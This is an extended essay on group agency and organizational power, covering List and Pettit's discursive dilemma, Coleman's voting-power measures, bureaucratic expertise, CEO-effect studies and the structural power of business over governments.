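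Lars Moen, a political philosopher, denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict and explain what they do. He thinks that List and Pettit do not fully account for how members act strategically towards one another. In the table, every premise passes by a single vote, so employee A, who doesn't want the company to buy the guard, could block the purchase by saying that the danger is trivial even though she thinks it serious. B and C could each block it in the same way. We would then predict the decision correctly by asking what the employees wanted, but not by assuming that the company reasons from their sincere views.

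A would need to have some idea of how the others would vote, and to care more about her pay than about answering honestly. Judges who have to publish their reasons may find it harder to vote this way than employees in a secret ballot, so the objection is likely to succeed against some groups and fail against others. List says that internal disagreements and power struggles don't count against a group's agency as long as we still need to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does overall. Strategic voting matters because it can remove that need.

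Developmental psychology also offers an alternative to the first premise. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of Michael Tomasello, who draws on experiments to explain how individuals came to coordinate their intentions. If people can do things together simply by coordinating, there may be no need to posit a group agent as well. Coordination seems to be a good explanation of a hunting party or of friends moving a piano, which List wouldn't count as group agents anyway, but it is less clear that it explains a company with thousands of employees, most of whom have never met.

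A critic could also accept that groups are real but deny that they are agents. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting argues that groups have as good a claim to be entities as individual people do, and that our words for them refer to something real provided that we can manipulate it. But he thinks a group can't be an agent in its own right, and that social scientists should keep explaining things through individuals. List's second premise is about properties as well as entities, so Botting's distinction doesn't refute it, but it does mean that List needs evidence specifically about agency. For example, a tax may change how much a firm invests. On Botting's view, that might be a reason to think the firm is real, but it wouldn't show whether the firm wants anything.

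### "As if" intentions

In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez holds that corporations only act "as if" they had intentions, which implies that a group never literally wants anything. He also claims that individual members are always causally responsible for what a corporation does. List and Pettit can accept the claim about causal responsibility, since they agree that a group's judgments depend entirely on its members, but they reject the "as if" view.

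Velasquez also thinks that a core argument for separate corporate agency rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. Presumably he means that a corporation can have features that no single member has without being anything more than its members together. Three people can together weigh two hundred kilograms, though none of them does alone, and we don't conclude that there is a fourth thing with that weight. A follower of Velasquez could likewise say that the employees together, using their rule, decided to buy the guard.

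This works better for decisions than for beliefs. It is natural to say that the three decided together, but odd to say that they together believe the company should buy the guard when each believes the opposite. Velasquez could accept this and conclude that nobody has the belief and that the company only behaves as if it did.

Whether that is a concession depends on what a belief is. List draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, by which something is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. By that test, an "as if" intention is an intention if we can predict behaviour well enough by attributing it. Velasquez thinks literal intentions need a conscious mind, so for him successful prediction could never be enough. The voting theorem can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept its proof.

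Pettit has separately defended group agents against the charge that they are fictions. He distinguishes three versions of the charge: that talk of a group's beliefs is metaphor, that the beliefs belong to certain individuals, and that social theory could do without group agents. The discursive dilemma helps him most against the second version, since none of the employees has the belief that the company acts on. The third version repeats the dispute about List's first premise, which remains open. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) disputes List and Pettit's claim that group agency is real.

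### Members who can change the rules

The employees adopted the rule about voting on premises, and they could presumably abandon it once they saw where it led. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, compare a corporation to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he must do what the neuroscientist wants. They argue that a corporation can act only through its members and has no meaningful way to refuse them. They grant for the sake of argument that it has beliefs and intentions, and conclude that it would still have an excuse for nearly everything it did. The comparison also makes it less clear in what sense the beliefs are the corporation's own.

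The neuroscientist comparison fits the three employees rather badly, because the neuroscientist gets what he wants and none of the employees wanted the guard. Some groups also can't change their rules at will. A court has to follow legal doctrine, and a promotions committee may have to apply criteria that somebody else chose. The employees are freer, but they would need to act together to repeal the rule. A company that drops its procedure whenever the result is unwelcome will also find it hard to make commitments that others rely on.

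Bhargava and Velasquez also claim that if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, they would begin to remove the group's racist policies. That is plausible for policies the members recognize as racist. But a bank might keep refusing loans in certain districts because of an old rule that none of its current staff has thought to question. Members who can change a rule don't always do so, and until they do, the group may keep acting on a judgment that all of them would now reject.

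Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a related puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something looks like an action, so the group apparently needs to be an agent before it can become one. The puzzle is less troubling for a court, whose rules existed before its judges took their seats. Even in a new club, the founders could perhaps each agree to the rules as individuals, and the club would start to reason only when they began to follow those rules.

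### One agent or many?

Unlike Velasquez, the philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents, but she criticizes List and Pettit because she doubts that this makes agency social. List and Pettit treat human beings as the natural persons from whom group agents are built. Rovane replies that nobody is a unified agent by nature. It takes effort and will to have a single point of view from which to resolve conflicts among one's beliefs and goals. People can achieve this within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several. In her view, a group that achieves it becomes one individual agent with many bodies, and its deliberation is no more social than one person's private thinking.

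The company in the table doesn't look much like that. A, B and C keep their own opinions, and each disagrees with the company about the guard, so the workshop seems to contain four points of view, not one. Rovane could answer that the company becomes an agent only to the extent that its employees set their own preferences aside when they deliberate for it. Many people do this at work. A loan officer, for example, asks what the bank's policy requires and ignores whether she likes the applicant. But an employee who lies about the danger to protect her pay rise is still reasoning for herself, and if all three would do the same, it is doubtful that their company has a point of view.

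## Does an organization's power reduce to the power of its members?

Even a group with a point of view of its own can do nothing without people. The company in the table gets its guard only because somebody signs an order, and U.S. Steel closed the Youngstown mills only because people drafted notices, shut down furnaces and locked gates. Individualists often start from this fact and conclude that an organization's power is really the power of the people in it. But that conclusion can run together three claims:

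1. An organization cannot act unless some people act.
2. Any power that an organization has is a power of particular people, and we can restate it as theirs.
3. What individual people want, believe and do explains why the organization has its power and how it uses it.

Hardly anyone denies (1), and List and Pettit accept it. Claim (2) is a reduction in the strict sense, and it doesn't follow from (1). You can't sign a cheque unless the muscles in your hand move, but nobody thinks the muscles have the power to sign cheques. Claim (3) doesn't follow from (1) either. The bank with the old lending rule needs its clerks to refuse the loans, but the rule explains the refusals better than anything about the clerks.

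The last two claims are also independent of each other. The players' skills may explain how an orchestra can perform a symphony, though no player can perform one alone. Conversely, a charity's treasurer may have the power to sign its cheques, but to explain why she has it, one would have to describe the charity's rules and its arrangement with the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* likewise treats the dispute about explanation as only one of several between individualists and holists.

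### Power as something agents have

Much of the political scientist Keith Dowding's account of power supports individualists. He thinks that agents have power because of their resources, and that it is a mistake to infer from a map of the power structure that the structure itself has power. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definition of social power as an actor's ability to deliberately change other actors' incentives, and so help bring about outcomes. He adds that social power always depends on a coalition of people whose interests coincide or fit together.

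In an interview with New Philosopher, Dowding lists the relevant resources: information, authority, threats and offers, the ability to change everyone's incentives (as a government does with a tax), and reputation. David Roderick, the chairman of U.S. Steel, had most of these in 1979. He presumably knew the company's accounts, and he had authority over its managers and could reward or dismiss them. The closure also required other directors to agree and shareholders not to revolt. One could apparently explain the closure fully in this way, without treating U.S. Steel as a further actor.

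Dowding also warns against inferring power from success. Some voters are always in the majority, but each of them has one vote, just like the people who always lose. He allows that one might call the majority powerful as a group, but its members are just lucky to share one another's preferences. Similarly, a small shareholder who approves of everything the directors do has no power over them, even though she gets what she wants every year.

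Lukes and Haglund object that luck can't be the whole explanation when the same people keep getting their way, because political choices sustain the inequality between them and everyone else. Dowding answers that luck in his sense isn't chance and can be systematic, because a society may regularly give some people what they want without their having to act.

Dowding's principle that agents, not structures, have power supports (2) less than it first seems to. If a firm is an agent, as List thinks, the principle allows it to hold power. An individualist who wants to rule this out needs a separate argument that firms aren't agents, which returns the dispute to where the previous section left it.

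Nearly all of Roderick's resources came with his job, which presents another difficulty. An individualist can answer that the origin of a resource doesn't settle who has it. An heir got his money from his parents, but the power it gives him is still his own. That is true, but the heir keeps his money if he quarrels with his family, whereas Roderick would have lost the ability to close even one furnace if he had quarrelled with his board and left.

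### Whose side is the security guard on?

*The role of power in social explanation* (Menge, 2018) describes what it takes for a boss to have power over an employee. If she fires him, the human resources department has to stop his pay, security has to keep him out of the building, the IT department has to cut off his access to the server, and his colleagues have to stop working with him. She has this power only as long as these people side with her, because if they all ignored her, he would not lose his job.

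This counts against the simplest version of (2), on which a company's power is the power of whoever runs it. The individualist can also count everyone whose cooperation the boss needs. But some of those people are outside the company, since a bank must honour its payments and the police may have to remove a trespasser. The company's power would then perhaps reduce to the power of people, but not to the power of its members alone.

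Menge then imagines a boss whose colleagues carry out her decisions only because they adore her and can't bear to see her sad. She can still get people to work overtime, but she would lose that ability if she became less lovable, and we couldn't infer much about other bosses from her case. In most companies, though, a new manager whom nobody knows can usually dismiss people from her first day, because human resources staff respond to her post and expect everyone else to do so too.

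Some theorists therefore connect power with social positions. Menge cites Jeffrey Isaac, who grounds an agent's powers in the lasting relations it takes part in. A teacher can set and grade assignments because of the relation between teachers and students, even if a particular class is out of control. *The ontology of power*, an essay on what kinds of things exist in society, uses the example of Dick Cheney, the American vice-president from 2001 to 2009. He hadn't changed, but he was powerful at one time and not at another because his access to levers of power and to the people who could work them had changed.

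Cheney is also a difficult case for the view that power comes entirely from the post, because earlier vice-presidents held the same constitutional office and usually had much less influence. According to the essay, a good position is necessary for power but not sufficient, and some people may be better than others at using one. Someone also has to hold an office before it can be used to make decisions. The view is most plausible as an account of how people come to have power, and in that form it is compatible with (2). The chairman himself has the power to close the mills, and he has it because he is chairman. But the view makes (3) much harder to defend, because his power is explained mostly by his relations to other people and the rules they follow.

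### Powers of the whole

In *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers*, Elder-Vass argues that organizations have causal powers of their own. He is a critical realist, one of a school of philosophers and social scientists who hold that things have real tendencies to produce effects, and that these tendencies depend on how the things' parts fit together. His example is a hi-fi system, in which one part reads the disc, another amplifies the current, and a third moves the air. None of the parts can reproduce music alone, and together they can do so only when they are properly connected.

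An organization consists of people, and sometimes material things, related to one another by roles. Elder-Vass understands a role as a bundle of norms about how someone in a given position should act. Because people follow these norms, a shop assistant can sell goods that belong to the company, and a customer who hands the assistant money correctly believes that she is paying the company. Elder-Vass concludes that organizations have powers that their members would not have, even collectively, if they were not organized in this way.

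An individualist will want to explain the sale by what the assistant, the customer and the shop's owner each do. Elder-Vass accepts that such an explanation may well be possible, but he denies that it removes the power of the whole. Similarly, an engineer can explain how a hi-fi plays music without removing its power to play it. So (3) could be true, or largely true, even if (2) is false.

The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that powers of the whole are rather common. Two people standing at opposite ends of a piano can carry it, even if neither could lift it alone. Elder-Vass attributes causal powers even to queues, and to markets that produce economic crises nobody intended. A market can throw thousands of people out of work, but on Lazar's account it can't have power over them, because it has no goals. To show that an organization has power over people, Elder-Vass's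 argument must therefore be combined with an argument that the organization, unlike a market, is an agent.

Chassagnon (2013), in *Towards a Social Ontology of the Firm*, makes the stronger claim that a firm has a collective causal power its parts don't have, and that it also changes those parts by shaping how employees think and what they identify with. Such shaping is plausible for anyone who has spent twenty years in one company. He also says that if the firm perishes, its components perish too, which can only be true of them as components. The Youngstown steelworkers stopped being employees when the mills closed, but they still existed and could sue.

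### Five people and two voting rules

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed how a body's voting rules affect its power to act as a whole. He measured this power as the number of voting patterns that pass a motion, divided by the number of possible patterns.

If the five members of a board each vote yes or no, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible voting patterns. Under majority rule, a motion passes if three, four or five members vote for it, which happens in 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 patterns, so the board's power to act is 16/32, or 0.5. If the board has to be unanimous, only one pattern passes a motion, and its power to act is 1/32, or about 0.03.

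We can also count how often one member's vote is decisive. The other four can vote in 16 ways. Under majority rule, the fifth member decides the outcome in the 6 cases where they split two against two. Under unanimity, she decides it only in the 1 case where all four vote yes.

| Votes needed | Patterns that pass (of 32) | Board's power to act | Member's chance of being decisive | Member's power to block |
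|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.50 | 6/16 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.19 | 4/16 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 1/16 | 1.00 |

A board of the same five people, with the same money, talents and opinions, is sixteen times as powerful under one rule as under the other. This looks like a counterexample to (2), since the organization's power changes without any change in its members.

The individualist can fairly reply that facts about what people can do determine every figure in the table. Under majority rule, any three members can pass a motion, and under unanimity only all five together can. Members also gain power to prevent action as the board loses power to act. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) sets out Coleman's separate measure of this preventive power, which is the share of successful votes that would have failed without a given member. The last column shows it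 rising from 0.38 to 1 under unanimity, where the board can do very little because every member has a veto.

This explains the board's power without adding anything mysterious. Whether it establishes (2) depends on which of the members' powers we count. If we include the powers they have under the board's rules, (2) looks true, but those powers depend heavily on the rules. The difference between 0.5 and 0.03 comes from a rule, not from anything about the five people. If we count only the powers the members would have without the board, (2) is false. I suspect that many individualists have the first version in mind and many of their opponents are attacking the second.

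The measure treats every voting pattern as equally likely. *Voting in the European Union* stresses that such indices describe potential voting power and ignore things like party discipline. For example, five sisters who always agree can run a company well under a unanimity rule, even though most possible voting patterns would block a decision.

Coleman applied his analysis to the United Nations Security Council and found that its original rules nearly immobilized it, and that adding four members made it even less able to act. We can check this by counting the voting patterns that pass a resolution, treating abstentions as votes against. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible patterns passed, or 2.8 per cent. Since 1965 the council has had fifteen members and needed nine votes, again including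 the permanent five, so 848 of 32,768 patterns pass, or 2.6 per cent.

### Where the power goes

In *Loss of Power* (1973), Coleman argued that people as a whole can lose power to organizations. He started from an observation by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American companies in the 1930s. The owner of a field decides what to plant and keeps the profit, whereas a shareholder in a farming company receives some of the profit while somebody else decides what to plant. Coleman claimed that people give organizations the right to use their resources, through investment or membership, because they benefit more that way, but that they lose power in exchange. In a later book, he described a growing asymmetry between individuals and the "corporate actors" they deal with every day, such as governments, companies and trade unions.

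The obvious objection is that a person at the farming company still decides what to plant. If shareholders have lost power to managers, people as a whole haven't lost any. Coleman needs cases in which some people lose power that nobody else gains. The unanimous board suggests how that might happen. Suppose that five farmers, each of whom could plant what he liked, pool their land and agree to plant nothing without unanimous consent. Each gains a veto over the others' land but can no longer get anything planted on his own. A large company may be similar in practice if its managers must satisfy lawyers, lenders, auditors and one another before they can change anything important. In that case, perhaps nobody in it has anything like the freedom that the shareholders gave up.

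In *Foundations of Social Theory*, Coleman calls his position a special variant of methodological individualism, the view that social scientists should explain what happens in society through the actions of individuals. He wanted explanations that help people to intervene, and thought these would usually have to go below the level of the system, though not always down to individual persons. He was content to treat nations as the players in a game when the question was about Europe as a whole. So one can regard organizations as actors that take power from people, as he did, and still hope that the actions of individuals will explain how organizations do it.

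The German-born sociologist Robert Michels had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Political Parties* (1911), where he wrote, "Who says organization, says oligarchy". In his view, a few leaders capture an organization's power, so the organization doesn't take power away from people in general. He focused on socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, which should have been the least likely to let this happen. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything at meetings, so it appoints full-time officials. These officials learn how to run the party, control its newspapers and funds, and become difficult to replace. Most members are busy, and grateful that somebody else is doing the work. The officials then come to care more about keeping the party going, and keeping their own positions in it, than about socialism.

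*Union Democracy* (1956), which Coleman wrote with Seymour Martin Lipset and Martin Trow, describes one of the best-known exceptions, the International Typographical Union. In this American printers' union, two organized parties competed for office and regularly voted each other's leaders out. Printers had an unusually strong social life together and many ways to learn political skills outside the union's administration. Michels therefore seems to have found a strong tendency rather than a law.

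His account is also more about who controls an organization than about whether its power belongs only to those people. If the party's leaders had resigned together and taken only their private possessions, the few dozen men would still have been articulate, but they would no longer have had a newspaper. The American sociologist Domhoff defends a similar modern view, that the owners and top executives of corporations, banks and other large businesses dominate the United States. He attributes domination to people, but he identifies them by what they own and the posts they hold. Both men could be right about who benefits even if (3) is false.

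### Servants who know more than their masters

Government departments are a harder case for the view that an organization's power belongs to the people at the top. Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains, wanted social scientists to explain large-scale events through people's actions because actions have motives we can understand. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he applied this to officials and the politicians who are supposed to direct them. A minister arrives knowing little about, say, managing ports, while the officials have spent their careers on it, know what earlier ministers tried, and control the files. Weber compared the politician to a dilettante facing an expert, and thought that officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

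Max Weber gave the example of Frederick the Great, who issued angry decrees against serfdom that came to nothing because his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur. As an absolute monarch, Frederick could dismiss any of these officials, but he couldn't administer Prussia without them or easily find out which of them were ignoring him.

Economists later described such relations as those between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about it. William Niskanen's influential model in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) assumes that a government bureau wants the largest budget it can get, that only the bureau knows what its work costs, and that it can offer legislators a whole programme to accept or reject.

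Suppose that a food inspector costs $100,000 a year. The first inspector is worth $200,000 to the legislators, and each further one is worth $1,000 less than the last. If the legislators knew the cost, they would hire about a hundred, because any more would cost more than they are worth. Those hundred would be worth about $5 million more than they cost. But the bureau can ask for two hundred. The second hundred cost about $5 million more than they are worth, so the legislators end up roughly where they would be with no inspectors and have no reason to refuse. With these straight-line assumptions, the bureau can be twice as big as the legislators would want.

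Real legislators can do more than say yes or no. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that members of Congress needn't inspect agencies constantly because they can rely on complaints from citizens and interest groups, which work like a fire alarm. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, looked at the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress attacked at the end of the 1970s as out of control. They found that its activism had suited the senators who earlier sat on its oversight subcommittee, most of whom had since left. The agency that seemed to be defying Congress was perhaps still doing what its previous overseers had wanted.

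Expertise thus gives officials some power over politicians, and the amount depends on how easily the politicians can check what they do. It is less clear that this power belongs to the officials individually. No single person knows everything that the ports department knows, and when an official retires, the department loses her memories but keeps the files. If a minister replaced the three most obstructive people, their successors might tell him much the same thing, because they would have read the same files and talked to the same colleagues.

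### What happens when the leader changes

If an organization's power were its leader's, we might expect the organization to change a good deal when its leader does. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 top managers who moved between some 600 large American companies. Because each manager appeared in at least two companies, they could separate what was typical of the manager from what was typical of the firm. Managers had recognizable styles: some borrowed more wherever they went, and others bought more companies. Accounting for who the managers were explained about five percentage points more of the variation in firms' return on assets.

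Managers don't move at random, though. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a cost-cutter, and the cuts may then be wrongly attributed to his style. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore examined chief executives who left for reasons such as death or ill health. Firms' policies didn't change unusually after these departures, but they did after departures that the board probably influenced.

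In *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (2015), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick analysed more than 18,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1950 and 2009. They divided the variation in performance into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The chief executive's part grew from roughly 13 per cent in the first twenty years to roughly 25 per cent in the last twenty.

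Markus Fitza (2014) had already objected that such studies mistake chance for leadership. If a company's annual results were pure luck and each chief executive served five years, some would happen to have better years than others. The average of five random results has one fifth the variance of a single result, so a researcher comparing these averages would associate about 20 per cent of the variance with chief executives who made no difference. Quigley and Scott Graffin (2017) replied with a statistical method that partly allows for this, and still found an effect well above chance. Fitza answered that most of that effect was chance.

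In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used a neater test for countries. They identified 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing was unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the years before and after each death. Growth changed by more than it normally does from one period to the next, and they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) raises annual growth by around 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures, but they found no effect in democracies. This fits the idea that a state's rules affect how much of its power one person can use.

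These percentages measure how much outcomes differ because leaders differ. They don't show that a chief executive holds a quarter of a company's power and the organization or the market holds the rest. If every leader makes the same choice, the percentage is zero. No American president since 1945 has used a nuclear weapon, so differences between presidents explain none of the variation in nuclear attacks, yet each of them could have ordered one.

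The share also depends on how much other factors affect profits. The head of an oil company may have as much control over her company as the head of a biscuit company has, but she will account for less of the variation in profits because the price of oil fluctuates so much. Profit is also only one outcome, and a chairman who has little effect on the return on assets over ten years can still decide which of two towns loses its steel mill.

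These studies are better evidence about (3) than about (2). List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, argue that we need explanations above the level of individuals when a pattern persists despite changes in what the individuals are like or do. If a different board would also have closed the Youngstown mills, (3) looks wrong about the closure, even though Roderick and his fellow directors might have been able to keep the mills open at a loss for another year.

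## How can business have power over governments without asking for anything?

If almost any board of directors would have closed the Youngstown mills, a mayor could have predicted the closure without hearing from U.S. Steel. Politicians often make such predictions and adjust their policies to them. A town that wants to keep a factory may drop a plan to raise business taxes because it expects that the owner would leave if taxes rose, even if the owner has never mentioned taxes. The owner's power is structural because it comes from the town's dependence on the owner. Instrumental power takes deliberate effort, such as lobbying ministers or donating to their campaigns.

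Many American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s were pluralists, who thought power was spread widely among competing groups, of which business was only one. Pierson (2015), in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, describes how two leading pluralists, Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, changed their minds. In 1976 they wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as just another interest group. Lindblom explained why in *Politics and Markets* (1977). That same year, the sociologist Fred Block reached much the same view from a Marxist starting point.

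### From investment to policy

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a market economy, private owners decide where, when and how much to invest.
2. They invest if they expect a profit. Otherwise they keep their money or take it elsewhere.
3. Their investment largely determines how many people have jobs and how much tax the government collects.
4. Governments need revenue, and voters tend to punish them when jobs disappear.
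5. So officials who want to stay in office avoid policies that they expect to deter investment.

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, emphasize that this pressure arises automatically. Thousands of firms each look at their own accounts, and nobody has to organize them or tell the government what they want. Lindblom compared the market to a prison, because the punishment for an unwelcome policy follows without anybody ordering it. (Whether a power that nobody exercises belongs to anyone is a separate matter.)

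Suppose a government taxes profits at 20 per cent and taxable profits are 100, so it collects 20. A minister proposes raising the rate to 25 per cent. That would raise 25 if profits stayed the same, but her officials expect firms to cut back or leave, reducing taxable profits to 70. The new rate would then raise 17.5, and people would lose their jobs as well. She drops the idea, though no firm lobbied against it and perhaps none had heard of it.

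Her decision depends on the forecast of 70. At the higher rate, the government breaks even if taxable profits fall to 80. If her officials had forecast 90, the tax would have raised 22.5 and she might have gone ahead, though she would still have had to answer for some lost jobs. Because she left the rate alone, she will never know whether the forecast was right.

### A tax that doesn't deter investment

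Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined this reasoning with a formal model. They concluded that the theory is false in one sense, because once the right taxes and transfers are in place, owners will keep investing under almost any division of consumption between themselves and wage earners.

Suppose a factory owner has made a profit of 100. He can take it out and spend it, or he can invest it and take out 110 next year. An ordinary 40 per cent tax on the gain of 10 would leave him with 106, a return of 6 per cent instead of 10, and he might decide not to invest. The government could instead tax only the money he takes out for himself.

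| | Take out 100 now | Invest, and take out 110 next year |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 110 |
| 40% tax in both years | 60 | 66 |
| 40% tax from next year only | 100 | 66 |

If the tax applies in both years, the owner is much poorer, but he still gets 10 per cent more by investing. At any tax rate *t* below 100 per cent, he keeps 100 × (1 − *t*) if he takes the money now and 110 × (1 − *t*) if he invests it. The tax reduces both amounts in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is better.

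The last row shows why Przeworski and Wallerstein don't reject the theory altogether. A policy that wouldn't reduce investment once in place can still reduce it beforehand, while people are expecting the policy. If the owner expects the tax to start next year, he should take his money out now. A party that campaigns on such a tax could therefore cause a slump before collecting anything, and lose the following election because of it.

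The example also assumes that the owner can't escape the tax by moving. If he could invest in another country and spend the 110 there untaxed, he would compare 110 abroad with 66 at home. Owners' power over a government therefore depends on which taxes it can levy, what they expect it to do next, and where else they can go.

### Why business sometimes loses

Governments do pass laws that most businesses oppose. Hacker and Pierson report that critics replied to Lindblom, who had compared the market to a prison, that it must still leave governments a lot of room to act. The political scientist David Vogel made this objection in detail. Business lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer protection in the United States around 1970, which is hard to explain if governments always defer to investors.

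Hacker and Pierson argue that structural power varies. It is weaker when a firm can't easily move, and a policy that hardly affects profits doesn't trigger it at all. Firms also differ, so a law that drives some away may attract others. And a government can see from a fall in investment that something is wrong, but not what to do about it, which leaves room for lobbyists to influence the details.

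Hacker and Pierson tested this on American social policy. Before the Great Depression, the states were responsible for most of it, and a firm could move between states much more easily than between countries. They checked, one by one, the other things that should be true if fear of losing business was the main obstacle to reform.

If this is right, we would expect states to have passed only the reforms that cost employers little. They adopted compensation for injured workers, but employers wanted it because they were tired of unpredictable lawsuits. No state introduced old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. Six states had passed old-age pension laws by then, but these let each county decide whether to pay, and only about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension.

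States should also have been willing to spend on things business liked. Education and highways grew from 41.5 to 52.1 per cent of state and local spending between 1902 and 1927, while the share for public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. And reform should have been easier in places with less industry to lose. Fifteen states passed minimum wage laws for women, but Massachusetts was the only one in the industrial Midwest and Northeast, and it relied on bad publicity to enforce its law.

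The geographical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because industrial states also had more employers to lobby against these laws, and the unions there usually opposed them too. Hacker and Pierson's last piece of evidence is harder to explain by lobbying. Reformers and officials in many states spent years trying to negotiate agreements for several states to adopt the same rules together. Politicians who disliked social insurance would have had no reason to do this, but it makes sense if they wanted reform and feared that firms would move to neighboring states.

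The Depression weakened the threat of disinvestment and moved reform from the states to Washington. By 1933 a third of American workers had no job, and investment had already collapsed, so investors could hardly threaten to withdraw it. A company could avoid a tax in Ohio by moving to Indiana, but a federal payroll tax applied in both. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, although Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised on the plan, estimated that only about 5 per cent of employers supported anything like it.

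Business had also lost much of its instrumental power by then. The Republicans, its main allies, had shrunk to a small minority in Congress, and unions and a mass movement for pensions were growing. Since both kinds of power fell at once, we can't tell from this case how much each decline mattered. Paster (2015) notes in *Bringing Power Back In*, a review of this literature, that Domhoff denies there was any decline, partly because some prominent businessmen supported the Act. Hacker and Pierson reply that most of these supporters expected something worse if they refused. Employers who supported the Act for that reason could appear to have won even though they got an outcome they disliked.

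Vogel found that American business had most influence when the public thought the economy was weak, which seems to contradict what happened in the Depression, when business lost influence. Both may be true, because people in an ordinary recession fear losing the investment that remains, whereas by 1933 there was little investment left to lose.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) found that low business investment was associated with lower corporate tax burdens in 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984, especially during economic crises, though Paster describes the effect as small. Dennis Quinn and Robert Shapiro (1991) found that corporate tax cuts in the United States were associated with business donations to campaigns, but not with falls in investment.

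Results like Quinn and Shapiro's are weak evidence against structural power, because officials may act before investment falls. If officials always gave investors what they wanted in time, investment would never drop, and a researcher would find no link between drops in investment and tax cuts, even if fear of a drop explained every decision.

### Banks that did nothing

In the financial crisis of 2008, ministers had to consider rescuing a large bank whatever its executives said, because its collapse might have ruined other banks and much of the economy. The bank didn't have to threaten to leave or stop investing. *Politics in the Interest of Capital* (Woll, 2015) compares the rescues in the United States and five European countries. In several countries, the government itself urged the banks to organize, because it hoped they would pay part of the cost.

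Banks in France and Denmark worked with their governments on a joint plan. In the United States and Germany, banks agreed on weak compromises that soon fell apart. Woll argues that doing nothing gave banks more power than organizing would have, because they could expect the government to step in anyway, and a joint plan would have obliged them to make concessions.

The banks certainly benefited from their disunity, but they may not have chosen it. Rivals who distrust each other may fail to cooperate even when they want to. On Dowding's account, a bank rescued in this way is systematically lucky rather than powerful. Woll could reply that the ministers would have acted differently if the bank had been small enough to fail safely, and that its size gives it power over them whether or not it has a strategy.

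In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found a case in which a bank deliberately used such a position. In October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a total of $125 billion in government capital. The chairman of Wells Fargo protested that his bank didn't need it, but all nine signed. They earned most of their money in the United States, so they couldn't safely defy its regulators.

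The British government also wanted all its big banks to take part in a rescue. But HSBC earned most of its revenue abroad and could refuse. The government ended up with large stakes in the weakest banks, without a share in a healthy one to offset its losses. HSBC had to say no, so this isn't a case of power without asking. But Wells Fargo had objected too, and the two banks differed mainly in how much each needed its home government.

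Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, proposes treating structural power as mutual dependence between business and the state. On this view, some companies can have leverage over a government, while other governments can play companies off against each other. This accounts for the frequent defeats of business more easily than the idea that capitalism favours every firm in the same way.

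### Fear, persuasion and lobbying

Scholars are interested in structural power partly because instrumental power has been hard to find. Pierson reports that large American corporations spend about thirteen dollars on lobbying for every dollar their political committees give to campaigns, yet political scientists have found little evidence that either changes how members of Congress vote. Woll describes a study of nearly a hundred randomly chosen issues in which the relationship between money and policy change was close to zero, partly because rich groups were often on both sides.

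Pierson thinks researchers have looked for influence in the wrong places, such as final votes, when much of it lies in deciding what gets voted on. That may be true, but failing to find one kind of power is not evidence of another. Anyone who claims that officials gave in out of fear needs evidence of what they feared.

Two Australian taxes show why this matters. Paster summarizes research by Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor, who found that a resource tax introduced in 1987 over fierce industry resistance had "no appreciable impact on investment levels". A later government proposed a new tax on mining profits. Its ministers didn't believe the industry's warnings about lost investment either, but the mining companies ran a huge advertising campaign and persuaded many voters that the tax would lead to job losses. The government abandoned its original plan, and a much weaker version took effect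 in 2012.

In terms of the earlier example, the companies changed the voters' forecast from 90 to 70, and the minister gave way even though her own forecast was still 90. Bell concludes that business power depends on what people believe about investment. Because an advertising campaign is deliberate, the case also shows how firms can use instrumental power to create structural power.

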